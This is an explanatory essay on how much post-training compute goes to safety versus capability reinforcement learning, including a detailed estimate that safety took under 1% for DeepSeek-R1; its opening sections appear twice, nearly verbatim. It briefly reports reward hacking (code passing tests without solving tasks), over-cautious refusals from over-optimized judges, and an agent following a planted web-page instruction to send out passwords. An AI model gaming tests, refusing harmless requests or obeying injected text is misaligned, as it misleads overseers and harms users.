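# How much post-training compute goes to safety, and how much to capability reinforcement learning

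## What is being compared, and why might the share matter?

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it shapes how the model behaves and what it can do. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute, meaning arithmetic done by its chips, to use on post-training. Part of it teaches the model to solve problems, such as finding a bug or proving a theorem. Another part teaches the model how to behave, such as refusing to give a recipe for a nerve agent or leaving alone files that nobody asked it to change. How does the developer divide the compute, and does the division affect how safe the model is?

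The problem-solving part of post-training has grown very fast since late 2024. Many people in the field believe that the behavioural part is now a small share of the compute, though none of the leading developers that keep their methods private appears to publish the split. Estimating that share requires deciding what counts as behavioural training, which is easier with an understanding of what happens at each stage.

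### The stages of training

Pretraining has traditionally taken most of the compute. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from his course on post-training, says that models are usually pretrained on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more (a token is a word or part of one), drawn from the web, books, code and documents. At each position the model predicts the next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Every token counts equally, whether it comes from a chemistry textbook or a forum argument; *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a constant weight of 1 on each token. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but only continues text. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B writes George W. Bush and then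 goes on to the governor of Florida and John McCain. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, answers in two sentences and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but changes the data. The model now trains on prompts paired with good responses and learns to imitate the responses token by token. This mostly changes the form of its output, so that it answers a question where it would earlier have continued the text. By Lambert's rough count, OpenAI used about 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, and Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024. SFT can also teach skills. For example, a model gets better at mathematics by imitating long worked solutions from a stronger model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, pointed out in 2025 that this makes it unclear what should count as "reasoning training".

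In preference training the input is a prompt, two responses and a verdict on which is better. The verdict comes from a person or, more and more often, from another model. Lambert's example is a pair of one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue, where one names Rayleigh scattering and the other has light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". It would be hard to write a formula for what makes the first better, but easy to pick it. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns many such picks into a signal in two steps. The developer first trains a reward model, which gives any response a score r, and fits it so that

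P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A lead of two points, for instance, means that A should win about 88% of the time. Then the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. This is an expensive arrangement. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once: the one in training, a reference copy, the reward model, and a further model that estimates how much reward to expect. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a cheaper alternative, drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Either way the model's tone and helpfulness change, and often its readiness to refuse.

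Capability RL, often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), starts from problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at each problem. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of adding up the primes below 20. A program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model reached it. For code, the program runs the model's function on known inputs and checks the outputs. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, briefly describes GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the other attempts at the same problem. Training then makes the attempts that score better than their group more likely. The process repeats, often with the same problems. Lambert contrasts one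 or two passes over the data in ordinary instruction tuning with hundreds or thousands in RLVR. The model gets better at reaching right answers and learns habits such as checking its own steps.

The kind of judge affects the compute budget a good deal. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on post-training, Verma (2026) writes that preference tuning teaches taste against a learned judge, while RLVR teaches judgment against a program. A learned judge only approximates what people want. If the developer optimizes against it for too long, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, becoming longer, more flattering, or so cautious that the model refuses to explain how to kill a Linux process. A program that checks whether the answer is 77 is much harder to exploit, so the developer can keep training against it, although a model can sometimes pass a unit test without solving the problem.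 Part of the imbalance may therefore arise because developers can use more compute on automatically checked rewards before training goes wrong, whatever priority they give to safety.

Safety training and character training have no algorithm of their own. A developer can teach refusals through SFT examples, through preference pairs in which the harmless answer wins, or through reinforcement learning. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model criticizes and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, and also uses the principles to produce preference data. Character training uses the same methods to shape the model's values and manner. In *Lecture 13*, Lambert relays an account by Anthropic's Amanda Askell of how the company did this for Claude. Researchers wrote down a trait, and the model then wrote questions that would bring it out, answered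 them, and ranked its own answers by how well they showed the trait, all without human data. Anthropic has since confirmed that it also uses supervised training on a long document about who Claude should be.

Safety training aims to change what the model refuses and which dispositions it keeps from one conversation to the next. It uses the same methods as the other stages, and safety can be a purpose of both SFT and capability RL. Readers therefore can't find how much compute went to safety by looking for a stage with that name in a training report.

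### What changed with o1

In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine intelligence to a cake, with reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. The comparison was fair for language models for years, because reinforcement learning mostly meant RLHF, which had a reputation for adding style to abilities the model already had. Some researchers tried rewarding correct answers as early as 2022, but in Lambert's account their methods did not scale to the level of the later reasoning models.

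OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one attempt each, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. A chart in the same announcement mattered more for compute budgets, because it showed that OpenAI could make the model more accurate by using more compute for reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose steadily with compute plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required a multiple of the previous compute.

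Human judges preferred o1-preview, the early release of o1, to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some ordinary language tasks. OpenAI also taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them in the chain of thought. On difficult harmful prompts, including attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, the rate of safe responses rose from 71.4% for GPT-4o to 93.4% for o1-preview. The reasoning ability that came from capability training seems to have helped the safety training, so it is doubtful that the compute can be split cleanly between the two.

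Other developers followed, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* identifies RLHF as the focus of 2022 and RLVR as the focus of 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in hsu.cy (2025), described SFT and RLHF as thin, computationally minor stages and wrote that RLVR had "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining". Lambert's RLHF Book also describes reinforcement learning as taking a growing share of the compute for frontier models.

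Developers still do the older kind of training. Lambert notes that reasoning models go through large amounts of RLHF. The share that goes to behaviour can fall simply because the total has grown.

### Two definitions of the share

The narrow safety share is the part of post-training compute that goes to safety training and character training. The broad alignment share adds general preference training for helpfulness and style:

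narrow share = (safety + character) / all post-training compute

broad share = (safety + character + preference) / all post-training compute

Suppose a hypothetical developer uses 100 units of compute on post-training: 10 on general SFT, 20 on preference training, 5 on safety and character, and 65 on capability RL. Its narrow share is 5% and its broad share is 25%. If it then multiplies capability RL by ten and changes nothing else, the total rises to 685 units. The narrow share falls to about 0.7% and the broad share to about 3.6%, even though the model gets the same amount of safety training as before.

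Both definitions include work that someone worried about safety would want to leave out. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, lists helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and style together as things that preference training can increase. The broad share therefore counts a good deal of work on making answers pleasant to read as alignment. The narrow share includes less unrelated work, but it still covers things that have little to do with harm. Lambert remarks that character training often looks more like a tool for keeping users than for safety.

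Some training could count as either safety or capability work. Instruction following is the most common case. If a user asks for exactly four paragraphs, a program can count them, so a developer can put thousands of such requests into capability RL alongside mathematics problems. Yet following legitimate instructions is also close to the centre of what people mean by alignment. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on intended behaviour, requires the assistant to strive to follow all applicable instructions.

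Training a model to be honest about uncertainty is also hard to classify as safety or capability work. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats honesty as part of being ethical, but a model that can tell when it doesn't know something will also do better on any exam that penalizes wrong guesses. A developer could train this habit on quiz questions with known answers, and that training would look like capability RL in a breakdown of compute.

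A model training on coding tasks can sometimes earn its reward by writing code that passes the particular tests and does nothing else. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI observed instances of it when testing o1. When an engineer closes the loophole, the same rollouts train the model to be both a better programmer and more honest, so I doubt anyone at the company would classify the work as only safety or only capability.

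## What is being compared, and why might the share matter?

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict text. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it shapes how the model behaves and what it can do. Suppose a developer has a fixed post-training budget of compute, the amount of arithmetic the chips carry out. Part of the budget goes to teaching the model to solve problems, such as finding a bug or proving a theorem. Another part goes to teaching it how to behave, such as refusing a request for a nerve agent recipe or leaving alone the files nobody asked it to touch. How does the developer divide the budget, and does the division affect how safe the model is?

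The problem-solving part of post-training has grown very fast since late 2024. Many people in the field believe the behavioural part is now a small share of post-training compute, though none of the leading developers that keep their methods private appears to publish the split. Estimating that share requires deciding what to count as behavioural training, and it helps to know what happens at each stage.

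### The stages of training

Pretraining has traditionally taken most of the compute. The input is text from the web, books, code and documents. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) or more. The model predicts the next token at each position, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Every token counts the same, whether it comes from a chemistry textbook or a forum post; Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, express this as a constant weight of 1 on each. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but only continues text. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then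 goes on to the governor of Florida and John McCain. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through post-training, answers in two sentences and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but changes the data to prompts paired with good responses, which the model learns to imitate token by token. This mostly changes the form of the output, so that the model answers a question where it would earlier have continued the text. By Lambert's rough count, OpenAI used about 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, and Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024. SFT can also pass on skill. A model that learns to imitate long worked solutions from a stronger model gets better at mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, pointed out in 2025 that this makes it unclear what should count as "reasoning training".

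In preference training the input is a prompt, two responses and a verdict on which is better. The verdict comes from a person or, more and more often, from another model. Lambert's example is a pair of one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue, where one names Rayleigh scattering and the other has light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". It would be hard to write a formula for what makes the first better, but easy to pick it. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns many such picks into a signal in two steps. The developer first trains a reward model, which gives any response a score r, and fits it so that

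P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A lead of two points, for instance, means that A should win about 88% of the time. Then the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. This is an expensive arrangement. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once: the one in training, a reference copy, the reward model, and a further model that estimates how much reward to expect. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a cheaper alternative, drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Either way the model's tone and helpfulness change, and often its readiness to refuse.

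Capability RL, often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at each problem. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the example of adding up the primes below 20. A program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model reached it. For code, the program runs the model's function on known inputs and checks the outputs. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, briefly describes GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem and makes attempts that beat their group more likely. Training often repeats the same problems many times. Lambert contrasts one or two passes over the data in ordinary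 instruction tuning with hundreds or thousands in RLVR. The model gets better at finding right answers and learns habits such as correcting its own mistakes.

The kind of judge used in training matters a good deal for the compute budget. *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on post-training (Verma, 2026), says that preference tuning teaches taste against a learned judge, while RLVR teaches judgment against a program. A learned judge only approximates what people want. If the developer optimizes against it for too long, the score keeps climbing while the answers get worse. They may become longer, more flattering, or so cautious that the model refuses to explain how to kill a Linux process. A program that checks for 77 is much harder to fool, although a model can sometimes pass a unit test without solving the problem. The developer can therefore train against a program for longer. Part of the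 imbalance may exist because developers can use more compute on automatically checked rewards before training goes wrong, whatever priority they give to safety.

Safety training and character training use the same algorithms as other post-training. A developer can teach refusals through SFT examples, through preference pairs in which the harmless answer wins, or through reinforcement learning. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model criticizes and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, and uses the same principles to produce preference data. Character training uses these methods to shape a model's values and manner. In *Lecture 13*, Lambert relays an account by Anthropic's Amanda Askell of how the company did this for Claude. Researchers wrote down a trait, and the model came up with questions that would bring it out, answered them,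 and ranked its own answers by how well they showed the trait, all without human data. Anthropic has since confirmed that it also uses supervised training on a long document about who Claude should be.

Safety training aims to change what the model refuses and which dispositions it keeps from one conversation to the next. It can be part of either SFT or reinforcement learning, which also serve other purposes, so readers can't find how much compute it uses by looking up a safety stage in a training report.

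### What changed with o1

In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, with reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. The comparison fit language models for years, because reinforcement learning mostly meant RLHF, which had a reputation for adding style to abilities the model already had. Some researchers tried rewarding correct answers as early as 2022, but in Lambert's account their methods did not scale to the level of the later reasoning models.

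OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one attempt each, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. More important for compute budgets, a chart in the announcement showed that OpenAI could steadily raise accuracy by using more compute for reinforcement learning. The chart's compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute used.

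Human judges preferred o1-preview, the early release of OpenAI's o1, to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some ordinary language tasks. OpenAI also taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them in the chain of thought. On difficult harmful prompts, including attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, the rate of safe responses rose from 71.4% for GPT-4o to 93.4% for o1-preview, and OpenAI saw evidence that the ability to reason had directly helped. If so, some of the compute that went into reasoning also improved safety, so a clean split between safety and capability compute looks doubtful.

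Other developers followed, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka describes RLHF as the focus of 2022 and RLVR as the focus of 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described SFT and RLHF as thin, computationally minor stages and wrote that RLVR had "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining" (quoted in hsu.cy, 2025). Lambert also writes in his RLHF Book that reinforcement learning is taking a growing share of the compute for frontier models.

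Reasoning models still go through large amounts of RLHF, the older kind of training, as Lambert notes. The share of compute that goes to behaviour can fall simply because the total has grown.

### Two definitions of the share

The narrow safety share is the part of post-training compute that goes to safety training and character training. The broad alignment share adds general preference training for helpfulness and style:

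narrow share = (safety + character) / all post-training compute

broad share = (safety + character + preference) / all post-training compute

A hypothetical developer uses 100 units of compute for post-training: 10 for general SFT, 20 for preference training, 5 for safety and character, and 65 for capability RL. Its narrow share is 5% and its broad share is 25%. If it then uses ten times as much compute for capability RL and changes nothing else, the total rises to 685 units. The narrow share falls to about 0.7% and the broad share to about 3.6%, even though the model gets the same amount of safety training.

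Both definitions include work that someone worried about safety might not want to count. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, lists helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and style together as things that preference training can increase. The broad share therefore includes a good deal of work on making answers pleasant to read. The narrow share fits safety better, but it also includes work that has little to do with harm, such as character training, which Lambert says often looks more like a tool for keeping users than a tool for safety.

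Some training, such as training in instruction following, could count as either safety or capability training. If a user asks for exactly four paragraphs, a program can count them, so a developer can put thousands of such requests into capability RL alongside mathematics problems. But following legitimate instructions is also close to the centre of what people mean by alignment. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on intended behaviour, requires the assistant to strive to follow all applicable instructions.

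Honesty about uncertainty is similarly hard to classify. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats honesty as part of being ethical, but a model that can tell when it doesn't know something will also do better on any exam that deducts marks for wrong guesses. A developer could train this habit on quiz questions with known answers, and that training would look like capability RL in a breakdown of compute.

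A model training on coding tasks can sometimes earn its reward by writing code that passes the particular tests and does nothing else. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI observed instances of it when testing o1. If an engineer closes the loophole, the same rollouts train the model to be both a better programmer and more honest.

Respecting the limits of an assigned task is probably the hardest behavior to classify as safety or capability. An agent assigned to repair one program might come across a web page with a planted instruction to send out the user's passwords. Under the Model Spec, such text has no authority by default. An agent that obeys it has failed at safety and also strayed from its task. A developer can train against this in the same simulated environments that teach the agent to repair programs, by adding a penalty for overstepping to the reward. Calculating the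 penalty takes almost no compute, but the rollout takes a lot, and one could count all of that compute, or none of it, as safety training.

The least bad convention is to classify training by its purpose. Training counts toward the narrow share if the developer added it to prevent harmful, deceptive or unauthorized behaviour or to shape the model's values, whatever the algorithm. Where one rollout serves two purposes, a single figure would be falsely precise, so a range is better. Lambert suspects that in a truly great model all work on the data becomes character training to some degree, because every small tradeoff affects how the model sees itself and the world. On that view, there is no distinction between safety and capability training, but rewarding a model for a correct sum still seems different enough from rewarding it for a well-judged refusal to count the two separately.

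### The gap thesis

The reason to care about the share is the gap thesis, which holds that as AI systems improve, their capabilities carry over to situations unlike their training further than their alignment does. In his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares argued that many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, while nothing comparable pulls its goals toward the ones its developers prefer. Others argue that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, presents their case as well.

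Soares's reasoning does not depend on how compute is divided, but a simpler argument for the same conclusion does. Practice on many varied problems lets a skill carry over to new ones. If capability RL takes most of the compute, the model gets far more practice at succeeding than at behaving well, so its competence should hold up better than its conduct in unfamiliar situations. This argument works only if the imbalance is real and compute is a fair measure of how deeply each kind of training shapes the model and how widely its effects generalize.

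## How is the share calculated, and what does it come to for DeepSeek-R1?

DeepSeek doesn't report what share of R1's post-training compute went to safety, but outsiders can estimate it from published figures and some assumptions. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and the supplement to its Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, list training problems, training steps and hours of chip time. Training for harmlessness probably took about 2% of the model's attempts in the last stage of reinforcement learning, and less than 1% of all post-training compute.

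### The formula

For one kind of task in reinforcement learning, such as solving mathematics problems or declining harmful requests, the compute is approximately

compute ≈ P × G × L × c × N + scoring

where P is the number of prompts the developer draws (counting repeats), G is the number of rollouts per prompt, L is the average length of a rollout in tokens, and N is the number of parameters, or internal numbers, that the model uses for each token. The factor c is the number of FLOP per parameter per token, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The safety share is this sum for the safety tasks divided by the sum for everything.

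The value of c depends on how often each token passes through a model. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training on it takes about 6, with 2 to run the token through the model again and 4 to work backward and find how each parameter should change. Many developers also run each token through a reference copy of the model, which takes another 2. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds these up to get 10 for GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also gets 10, or 12 if the developer makes a separate pass to recompute the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens when it generated them. Supervised fine-tuning takes only the 6 because no tokens are generated during training.

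In one run from that safety paper, a model with 3.09 billion parameters produced 19,200 rollouts totaling 14.3 million tokens, an average of about 745 each. The formula multiplies the 14.3 million tokens by the 3.09 billion parameters and by 10, which gives 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

A task's share of the prompts can be very different from its share of the FLOP. A developer may use one pool of prompts throughout training and another only near the end, so a task's share of the rollouts can differ from its share of the prompts. Rollouts also differ in length. A competition problem may need thousands of tokens of reasoning, far more than a one-paragraph refusal.

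Tokens don't all take the same amount of compute either. The same safety paper compares GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the parameters and only generates text, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Evolution strategies used 90,000 rollouts, nearly five times as many as GRPO, but GRPO used 1.2 to 1.3 times as much compute because each of its tokens took five times as much and its rollouts were longer.

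Developers can also discard rollouts before training on them, which raises generation's share of the compute. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), generation took about a quarter of GRPO's compute, as expected from 2 FLOP for generating and 6 for training. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of AI agents, it took 89%. *Divergent Paths* dropped groups in which every attempt at a problem earned the same reward, because GRPO learns by comparing rewards within a group. An easy task can therefore use a lot of generation compute and teach the model very little. Likewise, if the model already refuses a safety prompt every time and each refusal gets the same score, the rollouts use compute without changing the model.

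The last item is scoring, which takes almost no compute when a program compares an answer with 77. A reward model has to read the whole response, which adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token if it is as large as the model in training. Running code against many tests takes time, even if it needs no GPU (the kind of chip on which developers train models). DeepSeek reports that it did not apply large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering, because evaluating each attempt took too long.

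### What went into R1

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so N is 37 billion. DeepSeek's training system also ran a reference copy, so 10 is a reasonable value for c. Each rollout token therefore required about 3.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

The company first trained R1-Zero, an experimental model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then started again from V3-Base to make R1, in four stages:

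1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, made partly from R1-Zero's output.
2. A first stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 600,000 were reasoning and 200,000 were other things such as writing and translation.
4. A second stage of reinforcement learning, which added rewards for being helpful and harmless.

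Only the last of these stages had an explicit safety component. That stage used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The safety model scored the entire response, including the chain of thought, while the helpfulness model scored only the final summary.

### Safety's share of the rollouts

DeepSeek lists its reinforcement learning prompts by type: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic and 66,000 general prompts, for a total of 146,000. The supplement describes 12,000 harmlessness questions, which may or may not be among the 66,000 general prompts. The table labels the general prompts as covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, which suggests that they are included, but the text describes 66,000 questions about helpfulness and "additionally" 12,000 about harmlessness. It is also unclear whether the 17,000 code prompts include 8,000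 bug-fixing problems, because the text mentions these along with 17,000 problems from programming competitions. The full list therefore has between 146,000 and 166,000 prompts, and harmlessness makes up 7% to 8% of it.

That figure is a share of the listed prompts, and converting it to a share of rollouts requires the training schedule. The second stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question in the first stage and kept most of the settings for the second, so each step probably had 512 rollouts and the second stage about 870,000. General data was used only in the last 400 steps, or 24% of the stage. DeepSeek kept that part short because it found that more steps on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking.

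Suppose that the last 400 steps drew prompts in proportion to the table. Harmlessness then took

(12,000 / 146,000) × (400 / 1,700) ≈ 1.9%

of the stage's rollouts, or about 17,000 of them. The other readings of the table lower this to as little as 1.7%.

The assumption about proportions is the weak point, since DeepSeek doesn't report the mix of prompts in those 400 steps. At 32 questions per step, they used only 12,800 questions. If these were drawn proportionally, R1 trained on only about 1,050 of the 12,000 harmlessness questions. It would be a little odd to collect so many general prompts and then use so few, so DeepSeek may have used a higher proportion of them. If the last 400 steps used only general prompts, harmlessness took about 4% of the stage's rollouts. The maximum is 24%, if every prompt in those steps was about safety, but R1's large gains in helpfulness over the same period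 make this implausible.

DeepSeek's own numbers also give some reason to doubt that the table accurately describes the data the models were trained on. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions counting repeats. *DeepSeek-R1* equates this with 1.6 epochs, or passes through the data, which implies a pool of 208,000 questions. The table has 80,000 reasoning prompts, or 88,000 with the extra bug-fixing problems, so R1-Zero would have gone through them about four times. Even the whole list, with all the ambiguous entries counted as additional, gives 2.0 epochs. R1-Zero may have used a larger pool than the table shows, or DeepSeek may have defined an epoch differently. As Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) noted, the company did not publish its training data with the paper, so outsiders can't settle this by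 counting.

### Adjusting for length

DeepSeek does not report the length of its safety rollouts. The best available substitute is the supervised data from the third stage of R1's training. The supplement lists the number of samples in that data and their average length, and the shares below are calculated from those figures.

| Type | Samples | Average tokens | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
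|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49.1% | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26.2% | 36.4% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22.1% | 5.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same 6 FLOP per parameter for every token, so a category's share of the compute equals its share of the tokens. For general examples that is about 6% (177,812 examples × 1,419.8 tokens, out of 804,745 × 5,355.3). They are 22% of the examples, so counting examples would overstate their share of the compute nearly fourfold.

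The same correction applies to the second stage of reinforcement learning. The reasoning samples in the table average about 6,500 tokens, 4.6 times as many as the general samples. If the rollouts were about as long as the samples of the same type, the 17,000 harmlessness rollouts contained about 24 million of the 5.2 billion tokens, which lowers their share from 1.9% of the rollouts to about 0.5% of the tokens.

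This substitute isn't perfect. DeepSeek kept only correct and readable reasoning for the supervised data, and failed attempts in reinforcement learning may well be longer. On 2024 mathematics contests, the finished R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, and more than 18,000 on the hardest problems. Longer reasoning would lower the safety share further. However, the general examples are mostly tasks such as creative writing and factual questions, and they include simple greetings that R1 answers without reasoning. A hard safety prompt might require much more thought. If safety rollouts were as long as the mathematical ones, the share would return to about 2%.

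### Adding up the whole of post-training

The narrow share defined earlier is a share of all post-training compute, so the total has to include the other stages and the training of the safety reward model. DeepSeek trained that model with one pass over 106,000 prompts and model-generated responses, each labelled safe or unsafe, but doesn't report how much compute this took. If the responses were as long as the general examples, and if the reward model was the same size as R1 (as the helpfulness one was), training it took about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is three times the compute used to generate and score the safety rollouts.

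The first stage of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate, because DeepSeek doesn't give its number of steps. But it does report that R1-Zero's 10,400 steps took 198 hours and that training R1 took about 80 hours on the same number of chips. At the same pace, 80 hours would allow about 4,200 steps. Subtracting the second stage's 1,700 steps leaves roughly 2,500 for the first. This is slightly too high, since the 80 hours probably also cover the supervised fine-tuning.

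R1-Zero's rollouts grew longer during training, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200. An average of 4,000 to 6,500 tokens per rollout seems reasonable. The following estimates combine these figures and leave out the few thousand examples of the first fine-tuning stage, which make little difference.

| Part of training | Amount | Tokens processed | Estimated FLOP |
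|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 5.3 million rollouts | 21–34 billion | 8–13 × 10²¹ |
| R1, first reinforcement learning stage | about 1.3 million rollouts | about 8 billion | 3 × 10²¹ |
| R1, supervised fine-tuning | 804,745 samples, 2–3 passes | 9–13 billion | 2–3 × 10²¹ |
| R1, second reinforcement learning stage | 870,400 rollouts | about 5 billion | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Safety rollouts within that stage | about 17,000 rollouts | 24 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
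| Safety reward model, training | 106,000 responses | 150 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

On these figures, safety used about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP out of about 7.5 × 10²¹ for R1's own post-training, or 0.6%. Safety's share of the second reinforcement learning stage is about 2% when the reward models are included, so in this case the compute they use happens to offset the effect of short responses.

Safety's share also depends on whether R1-Zero's training counts as part of R1's. One could treat R1-Zero as a research experiment, since DeepSeek didn't continue training it to produce R1. But the company used R1-Zero's output to write the first examples that R1 learned from, so R1 would have been a different model without it. Counting R1-Zero adds 5.3 million rollouts to capability training and none to safety, which lowers safety's share of the FLOP to between 0.2% and 0.3%. Safety's share of rollouts is 1.9%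 in R1's second stage alone and 0.27% when R1-Zero's rollouts are added.

Safety's share would be about 0.05% if we included R1-Zero and ignored the reward model. It would be about 4% if we left out R1-Zero and assumed that the last 400 steps used only general prompts, that safety rollouts were as long as reasoning rollouts, and that every response used to train the safety reward model reached the maximum of 8,192 tokens. The 200,000 examples of non-reasoning data, part of which DeepSeek reused from its earlier V3 model, may also have included some refusals. The supplement mentions writing, factual questions, translation and the model's knowledge of itself, but no safety category. Even if every general example in the supervised data had been about safety, the total would rise only to about 6%. A figure below 1% is much more likely, because the higher estimates depend on several generous assumptions.

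The broad share is about 2% without R1-Zero and somewhat under 1% with it. These figures include the compute used to train the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, but not the compute used to make the pairs. DeepSeek had its V3 model compare each pair four times and discarded those without a clear winner, but there is no record of how many.

The reasoning stages arguably include some preference training. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered coding performance. Computing the reward takes almost no compute, but it affected a large number of compute-heavy rollouts. Counting all of those rollouts as preference training would make the broad share very large, which would seem to misdescribe a run that mostly taught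 a model to solve problems.

### Chip time and the comparison with pretraining

DeepSeek also published how many GPU-hours training took, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, and the dollar figures are based on a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the supervised data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
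| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek doesn't divide the 41,000 GPU-hours among R1's stages. If the 1,700 steps of the second stage ran at R1-Zero's pace, they took about 16,600 GPU-hours. Safety's share would be between 80 GPU-hours (going by tokens) and 320 (going by rollouts), or $160 to $640. Training the safety reward model may have added only about 30 GPU-hours if it ran as efficiently as pretraining. It therefore probably used more FLOP than safety's share of the second stage, but fewer GPU-hours.

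This reversal is possible because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic for the model. While the model writes a response one token at a time, much of the chip's capacity sits idle, and a few very long responses can hold up an entire batch. In a comparison of spending on research and on training, Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning's share will therefore usually be larger when measured in GPU-hours than in FLOP.

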